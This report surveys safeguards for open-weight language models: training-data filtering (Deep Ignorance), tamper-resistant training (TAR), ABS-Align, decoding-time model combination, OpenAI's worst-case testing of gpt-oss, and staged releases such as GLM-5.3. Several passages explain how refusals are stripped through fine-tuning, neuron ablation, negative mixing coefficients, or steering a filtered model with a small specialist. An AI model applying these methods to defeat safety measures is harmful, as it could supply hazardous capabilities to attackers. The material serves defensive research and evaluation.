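AlignBeam is further evidence that an unusual vocabulary would not keep a downloaded model from being combined with others, because its translation step needs only the two models' tokenizers. Other translation methods exist, and *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) presents a way of combining models that works with any of them. The models can also differ greatly in size. The same 3-billion-parameter Qwen anchor raised the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3%.

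The translation works the same way whether or not the anchor is aligned. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned anchor could steer a model towards harm, but did not test this. Their results concern refusals, which often begin with a few stock phrases and may be easier to preserve in a rough translation than detailed content.

Converting predictions to bytes, as described earlier, avoids the rough translation. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) described an exact conversion that requires no further training. The later *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* finds the probability of the next byte by adding the probabilities of all valid token sequences that would produce it. Its combination of Llama 3.1 8B with two small OLMo 2 models solved 76.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Llama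 alone solved 55.3% and the tuned OLMo model alone solved 51.9%, so combining models with different vocabularies can also improve detailed reasoning.

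## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Someone who controls decoding can leave out an added safeguard such as AlignBeam, and can outweigh a trained refusal by changing the mixing coefficients. Missing knowledge is harder to get around, because a decoder can only work with what the models have learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data of several language models. The filtered models withstood a far larger amount of hostile retraining than earlier safeguards had, but they could still use hazardous information that someone gave them.

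### Refusing and not knowing

A model trained to refuse a dangerous question may still know the answer, and fine-tuning it or combining it with another model at decoding time can make it give that answer. If the model never learned the answer, it may still comply, but its response will probably be vague or wrong.

EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance*, its article about the study, that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when users reach the model through interfaces the developer monitors. An open-weight release has no such interface.

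### Filtering the training documents

Deep Ignorance tested models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless facts and laboratory techniques close to dangerous ones. The paper did not directly test knowledge of actual weapons, but a model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from papers on the hazardous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest by their meaning. It had been trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, including scientific papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because the same facts can appear in many forms. The two-stage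 filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion contained more instructional and specialised text. They compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered ones:

- The strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage.
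- The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but used the second check in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of documents there.

Both filters also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred losing useful text to missing hazardous text.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio has a serious flaw as a test of knowledge. Its questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. All figures are percentages:

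| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 33.99 | 35.37 |
| Hazard-related biology, answers rated separately | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
| General knowledge | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05 | 57.88 | 55.53 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which could come from leftover knowledge or from an ability to spot likely answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

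The unfiltered model also had limited expertise. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. The results therefore don't establish how well filtering would work on a much larger model that could learn far more from the same documents.

### How much retraining the models withstood

For comparison, the researchers protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well.

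The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. They were less resistant when their internal activity was disturbed directly, which raised their multiple-choice scores considerably, but not their scores when they rated each answer separately.

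Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Honest users would therefore be less likely to undo filtering by accident than circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has yet established how much of this data an attacker would need.

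In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study supports a narrower claim, because it covers one field, relatively small models and a limited amount of retraining. According to the paper, other attacks could probably extract more.

Attacks may also become cheaper as AI improves. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker could use a capable model to help with the engineering, so a safeguard would mainly make the attack more expensive.

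### Hazardous information supplied at run time

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about a subject but not the ability to read about it.

Filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly on these questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text with the questions.

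Deep Ignorance notes that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the added danger may be small. This is convincing if the model can only pick an answer out of an abstract. A more capable model might also explain the document, connect it with others and help with practical problems. The experiment did not test these abilities.

The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. A company could train the model without the hazardous material and let only vetted researchers connect it to a database of that material.

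The team also tried adding false information about the filtered topics, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. When two other groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, their safety-trained models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so filtering out that part removes them. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to write an insult or to try to comply with a harmful request.

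A filtered model may therefore still need refusal training. Removing biology papers from its training data would not stop it from writing threats, and someone who removed its refusals could use it to write them.

Filtering has had mixed results so far. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but less well for narrow topics. They cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, but comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much they removed. In some subjects, it may be impossible to separate dangerous knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

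Filtering also becomes harder at larger scale. The filter has to work in many languages, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. A developer may not discover a mistake until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

### Tamper-resistant training

Filtering does not help a developer whose model has already learned the material. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method intended to make a safeguard in a finished model hard to undo.

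TAR begins by suppressing the hazardous knowledge with an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures the result and adjusts the original parameters so that the same attack would work less well. Training minimises

a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where a and b set the importance of each goal. For hazardous knowledge, an attack fails if the model remains uncertain about the next token in hazardous text.

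Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 25%:

| Hazardous subject | Score without TAR | Score with TAR | Average with TAR after attacks | Other subjects, without TAR | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
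| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

With each of the four other methods that Deep Ignorance tested, the average biosecurity score after the attacks was above 61%. TAR did much better, but it lowered the model's score in other subjects by about 11 percentage points.

It was less successful at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, adversarial prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

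### How tests overstated durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of these tests and found TAR much easier to defeat. They used the original code to run three of the biosecurity attacks five times each, and changed the random seed, which sets the chance details of training, for each run. In the original tests, the model had scored close to guessing after two of the attacks and about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the best score for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that the model is secure.

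Averages can also hide a weakness. The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues examined had been tested against 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset and general approach. Only two of the 28 were of the most effective type, so their success barely affected the average.

The format of a test can also make a model seem to know less than it does. An early TAR model scored about as well as guessing in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and checked its full answers. A later version corrected this but was too cautious with ordinary biology questions.

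The strongest evidence that TAR had not erased the knowledge is that fine-tuning on general biology papers, which did not contain the hazardous material, restored most of the model's score. Qi and colleagues reason that unrelated training could not have brought back knowledge the model had really lost. They found the same problem in another safeguard, RepNoise, where training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions.

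The filtered models passed a similar test when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia text. This test may have been easier than the one TAR failed, because the text was not specifically about biology, but circuit breaking still failed it.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers specify which changes a safeguard should withstand, just as a safe may be rated to resist common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They report that TAR's developers claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the revised TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such defences remain vulnerable.

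### ABS-Align: spreading refusal through the model

Fine-tuning is only one way to remove refusals from a downloaded model. Earlier research found that refusals can depend on a few thousand of the model's neurons, which are its small computing units, or on a single pattern in its internal activity. Disabling those neurons or that pattern can remove most refusals with little effect on the model's other abilities.

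In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) present a defence called ABS-Align. It identifies the neurons most important for refusal and switches them off a few at a time while training the rest of the model to refuse without them, then switches them back on at the end. The finished model has additional ways to refuse if someone disables the original neurons.

The threat model includes attackers who can inspect and alter the model's parameters and internal activity. It excludes hostile fine-tuning, the attack that TAR was meant to stop, so the results don't show whether ABS-Align would resist it.

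Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models. In the first two tests below, a score of 0 means that the model refused or gave no useful harmful information, and scores closer to 1 mean more specific and convincing harmful answers. The last test gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over ten kinds of disguise. Each cell gives the result without and then with ABS-Align:

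| Model | Important neurons removed | Refusal pattern suppressed | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% |

The defence improved results on disguised requests even though the training contained no examples of them. It also worked fairly well when the attack removed three times as many neurons, with scores between 0.25 and 0.39. An attack that chose neurons differently was more successful against Qwen3 4B, which scored 0.44 even with ABS-Align.

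When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma the same safety training without switching off the important neurons, its score in the first test fell only to 0.52.

Most general abilities changed by less than four percentage points, while truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14 points. The protected models wrongly refused at most 4% of harmless requests. That figure may understate the true rate, because the training data included 150 requests from the same collection as the 100 test requests.

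ABS-Align makes the model's refusals more robust but leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. It also doesn't protect other versions of the model, so anyone who has the original can still use the original.

### What combination could recover

None of the studies described here tests these safeguards against decoding-time combination. The closest is *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examines attacks that don't combine models but do leave the parameters unchanged. It covers three open-weight models, including one pretrained for safety and one with a safeguard designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Manipulating the prompt and the start of the response, or suppressing refusal inside the model, substantially increased harmful responses. Resistance to retraining therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks that leave the parameters unchanged.

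The likely effect of mixing must therefore be inferred from the formulas given earlier. ABS-Align would probably offer little protection, because the decoder uses only the model's predictions, regardless of how many neurons produced a refusal. A very confident refusal would have more influence on a mixture, but it would have none if the model's coefficient were zero. With a negative coefficient, greater confidence in refusing would push the mixture further away from refusal.

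Missing knowledge is different. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and two filtered models know so little that each gives every answer a probability of 25%. The product rule then gives every answer the same score:

0.25^w_1 × 0.25^w_2

After rescaling, each answer still has a probability of 25% for all values of the coefficients, including negative ones. Changing the coefficients could make the mixture more likely to answer, but the answer would still be a guess.

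Suppose we add a third model that gives the correct answer a probability of 85% and each other answer 5%. The mixture then gives the correct answer a probability of 58% if this model's coefficient is 0.5, and 85% if it is 1, with all of the knowledge coming from the third model.

Real models are rarely so evenly uncertain. The filtered models still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, and two models with different fragments of knowledge might do better together than either alone. The earlier combination of Llama and OLMo models solved more mathematics problems than its components did separately. But that experiment tested reasoning, and combining models may help less with recalling a specific fact that neither has learned.

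An attacker could also fine-tune a small model on hazardous documents and use it to steer a larger filtered one. This would avoid retraining the large model, but the attacker would still need the documents. Steering may also transfer facts poorly. In the earlier experiment, steering GPT-3.5 with a small model trained on news articles only slightly improved its answers about the news, though the API's limits restricted the test.

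Someone who already has a knowledgeable model without safeguards could ask it directly for dangerous information. Mixing it with a filtered model would be worthwhile mainly if the filtered model were better at reasoning or explaining. Filtering a release therefore offers more protection when the new model would be the first to have the dangerous knowledge than when equally capable unfiltered models are already available.

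Filtering also reduces the risk of publishing the pretrained checkpoint. Users can weaken refusals added later with that checkpoint, but if the developer filtered the data from the start, it also lacks the hazardous knowledge. The developer could then share the checkpoint with researchers without handing over the removed material.

Researchers could test much of this with existing models. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered and unfiltered versions with the same architecture, and versions with circuit breaking. Combining them with a range of coefficients would show how much of the missing knowledge an unfiltered model can supply, and whether circuit breaking still suppresses that knowledge.

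## gpt-oss: testing a model with its safeguards removed before release

Filtering can reduce what a model knows about dangerous subjects, but the developer still has to measure how much it knows before releasing it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which Bengio and colleagues describe as its first open-weight release since 2019. Its researchers made versions of the larger of the two gpt-oss models that no longer refused harmful requests and were as capable in biology and cybersecurity as they could make them. OpenAI concluded that even these versions fell short of its threshold for high risk, and it released both models on 5 August 2025.

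### The reasoning behind worst-case testing

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. A refusal rate is useful for a hosted model because the host can keep the safeguards in place. Once the parameters are public, the rate mainly shows what ordinary users will encounter.

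In worst-case testing, the developer assumes that someone will remove the model's safeguards, so it removes them first, measures what the model can do, and bases the release decision on the result. If the stripped model is too weak to be dangerous, the developer can release it without relying on refusals that may not last. If the model is dangerous, the test shows what harm is possible but not how likely it is, because it doesn't measure how many people have both the skill and the desire to remove the safeguards.

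In mid-2025, few developers tested models without their safeguards before releasing them. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), Meta said it had tested its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba had apparently tested Qwen 2.5 only with its safeguards intact. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1, although it later published some that it ran without service-level safeguards.

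### Larger models have more to hide

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to test a model with its safeguards in place. They tested Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion) before and after removing the safeguards with known methods. For each version, they multiplied the share of dangerous requests it complied with by its accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose biology questions *Deep Ignorance* also used. The "safety gap" is the difference between this product with safeguards and without them.

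On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed when the safeguards came off. It ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Putting these round figures together shows why the gap grows:

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance | Gap |
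|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Testing only the original models would show almost no difference between the smallest and the largest. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied much more often than the others even before the researchers removed any safeguards.

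The product is a crude measure because a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would still score 0.25 by guessing. This inflates the small models' scores and makes the growth look slower than it is. Dombrowski and colleagues note that their figures may overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones in WMDP. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering. Removing safeguards made some models noticeably worse at answering harmless trivia questions, but one method left the quality of answers almost unchanged, so an attacker could make a model comply without necessarily making it less capable.

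### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. Wallace and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could raise it to High in biology or cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from High in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

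OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. One adapted version of gpt-oss had a refusal rate of nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. Two others were also trained further to improve their abilities, one in biology and the other in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released any of the three versions.

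The main closed model for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. The open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. These are the biology results for the strengthened gpt-oss:

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
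|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

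On the first test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. A conventional safety report would have recorded that as a success, even though the model did better than the experts once its safeguards were removed.

o3 and the strengthened gpt-oss scored very close to each other on the test of unwritten knowledge. OpenAI ranks o3 first in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues put the strengthened gpt-oss one point ahead. Wallace and colleagues tested a version from just before release and warn that the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. A one-point difference either way is too small to mean much.

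SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the strengthened model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio also tried longer tasks. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 on these and went into less depth.

The further training made much less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into software to find a hidden string of text, the strengthened gpt-oss scored three points below o3. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity test, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated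 that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many failures could expose an attacker on a live system, though they might not matter to someone searching a copy of a program for flaws.

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two performed similarly. This suggests that the cuts removed little of what the tests measured. An attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing text, though the researchers say they did not try this.

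### How far below the threshold?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area. Outsiders can't easily judge how close it came. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

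This matters because o3 was close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. The case that gpt-oss was below High therefore relied heavily on protocol tests, which is presumably why OpenAI added a second one. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it had launched the month before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

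METR's review was also limited. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

In a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace said the study aimed to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. OpenAI's model card more cautiously describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools or techniques might raise them substantially. The model card's description seems more accurate, since the researchers had limited training data, used fairly simple tools and could not try everything. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the machine-learning professor David Krueger says more generally that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

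Zhang proposes that developers state in advance which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money and time. OpenAI did this in part, and its conclusion applies only to the kind of attacker it described. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model on a large scale for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. The company means no harm, but the new model might be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

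### Marginal and cumulative risk

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do, by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the strengthened gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. Because they had not strengthened the competing models in the same way, they probably underestimated what was already available and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

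The answer depended partly on when the comparison was made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing, and their strong results made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance over other open models. A competitor's release can therefore make a model more acceptable to publish even if the model itself hasn't changed.

It is also unclear which models the comparison should include. Downloadable models are the obvious baseline, because anyone can remove their safeguards too. A closed model may be equally capable, but its host can block requests and close accounts, so an attacker can't rely on it for the same help. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get from a closed model by getting around its safeguards. That is a reasonable upper limit, but assuming attackers already have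 that much help would make a new open-weight model look less risky than it is. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores at most five points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability. The best model scores 40, and each new release adds four points. Ten releases in a row would pass, raising the best score to 80. If the developers had also agreed on a ceiling of 60, the sixth release would have failed with a score of 64.

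The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" problem and argues that developers or regulators need to decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure marginal risk. It also notes that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. For example, vaccines or quicker detection of outbreaks would reduce the harm from the same biological knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also raise the problem of accumulation and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

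OpenAI's decision did include an absolute test, the High threshold, but the company sets that threshold itself and can revise it. An absolute limit also works only if nearly every developer keeps to it. Withholding a model prevents little harm if a competitor publishes an equivalent one a month later, so marginal risk remains an attractive test despite the objection.

The best open-weight models have become much more capable since gpt-oss, which raises the baseline for judging a new release. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated in August 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was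 only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The safety non-profit SaferAI ran those tests and found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. By the marginal standard, a new model that matched GLM-5.2 would add very little to what is already available, even though it would be far more capable than any model OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in 2025.

### Does the test cover combinations of models?

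OpenAI holds that a developer should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify an open-weight model. Combining models at decoding time leaves the parameters unchanged, but it can have a similar effect on the output. Wallace and colleagues did not try it, though they list "ensembling with other LLMs" among the methods that might have raised their scores.

The test is probably a good guide to what decoding could achieve with gpt-oss by itself. Changing the mixing coefficients would not supply missing knowledge. It could make refusals rarer, but the adapted versions already refused almost nothing. On the multiple-choice test of unwritten practical knowledge, the researchers also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which did not improve the score. Voting on finished answers is different from mixing predictions token by token,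 but the result suggests that combining gpt-oss with copies of itself adds little.

Combinations with other models are harder to rule out, because a mixture can outperform all of its components. This happened in the proxy-tuning experiments when a small mathematics model steered a large untuned one. A small biology model might do something similar for gpt-oss. OpenAI's strengthened version gives some idea of the result, since it had already received specialist training, but combining gpt-oss with a model that has different knowledge could produce a more capable system.

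OpenAI could have tested gpt-oss in combination with the models that existed in August 2025, but not with models published later, and gpt-oss will remain available to combine with those. A later model that is more dangerous by itself doesn't make the decision to release gpt-oss worse, because an attacker could use the new model without gpt-oss. The decision looks worse only if the two models together are more dangerous than the new model alone. This seems most likely when the new model is a small specialist that passes its own worst-case test but can steer a larger model.

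The developer of the later model is in a better position to check, because it knows which other models are already available. Before release, it could test its own model with the safeguards removed, in combination with the strongest of those models. Even a limited check would take much more work than testing one model, since each pair can be combined using many coefficients.

### Matching the evaluation to the risk

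Not every open-weight model needs the scrutiny that gpt-oss received. A small translation model poses little danger even without safeguards, and requiring a test that costs millions of dollars would stop most universities and small companies from publishing any model. Several works from 2026 therefore argue for evaluating models in proportion to their risk.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. A developer can begin with tests that are easy to run, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that clearly fails these is unlikely to succeed at harder, more realistic tasks, so the developer may be able to stop there. If nobody has yet estimated the risk, the plan to release a model openly can itself be a reason to choose a more demanding evaluation.

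The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them would need standardised tests, and one well below them only a simplified evaluation. This is practical, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk. As closed models improve, more capable models will count as "well below" them, so a model that qualified for the simplified evaluation in 2027 could be more dangerous than one that needed an audit in 2025. Requiring full testing for any model that reaches a fixed level of capability would solve this. The framework acknowledges that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm may follow.

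Current practice falls far short of either proposal. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open-weight ones. They proposed four criteria for proportional evaluation and checked 37 open-weight model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

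In August 2026, the United States had a voluntary safety review programme for AI models, but few of its details were public. The programme apparently excluded both American and Chinese open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

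## GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek: staged and conditional release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss and then released it to everyone at the same time. In 2026, two Chinese developers announced more gradual or conditional approaches. Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, first gave a few outsiders access to its GLM-5.3 model and published the parameters last. DeepSeek wrote a policy that could prevent some of its most capable models from being released for download. Because a developer can't undo an open-weight release, both companies tried to settle the safety questions beforehand.

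### The order of access to GLM-5.3

Z.ai said it was going slowly because of dual-use risks (the same abilities could help both defenders and attackers). Its earlier model, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it published in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access and offered the model through an API. It published the full parameters only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

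This one-sentence account leaves out how long each stage lasted, what the partners found and whether Z.ai changed the model as a result. It is also Z.ai's description of its own conduct. The case is good evidence that the developer of a capable open-weight model was willing to wait, but it doesn't show how much the wait reduced the danger.

### What a delay can achieve

A delay helps most against dangers that people can fix in the meantime. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a popular email program. The security partners find it in the first week, the program's maker issues a fix in the fourth, and 70% of users have installed the fix by the tenth. If the developer publishes the parameters in the tenth week, an attacker who finds the same flaw with the model can exploit it against only the remaining 30%. If the developer had published them immediately, attackers could have started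 looking for the flaw at the same time as defenders.

The benefit depends on which systems the partners test. They may test browsers and operating systems but never examine the software that runs a small town's water supply. It also depends on whether defences can be improved before the full release. A software company can issue a fix within weeks, but better defences against a biological threat, such as new vaccines, usually take much longer than any developer is likely to delay a release.

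The API stage lets the developer see how a large number of people use the model and correct faults before anyone has a copy. Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest monitoring abuse of comparable hosted models for clues to how people may misuse downloaded ones. These clues are imperfect because customers of a hosted service work behind its filters and usually can't retrain the model. If the API returns only text, they also can't combine the model's predictions with those of another model. Some of the most worrying uses therefore can't appear until the parameters are released.

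Delaying publication does not in itself change a model's parameters. If fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals on the first day of testing, it can still remove them on the day of publication, unless the developer has changed the model in the meantime. After publication, Z.ai could no longer recall or correct GLM-5.3, and its vetting of the first users no longer limited who could use it.

Z.ai and Concordia AI distinguish four groups who might misuse a published model: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with modest equipment, professional teams, and actors with resources close to the original developer's. A staged release can give only some of these groups access, whereas publishing the weights for download gives all four access at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then run without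 any special skill. Running the largest models still takes a lot of computing power, so Z.ai and Concordia AI think the risk from frontier open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

### Stages that need not end in a download

For GLM-5.3, the last stage was full publication. Thinking Machines had proposed a more open-ended version in July 2026, shortly after releasing Inkling. Under its proposal, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and may stop before publishing the parameters. The company describes a different purpose for each kind of access:

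| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Use the hosted model early | Find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the hosted model | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internal workings | Learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
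| The public | Use a monitored service | Reveal patterns of misuse while the host can still respond |
| Anyone | Download the parameters | Study, adapt and run the model independently |

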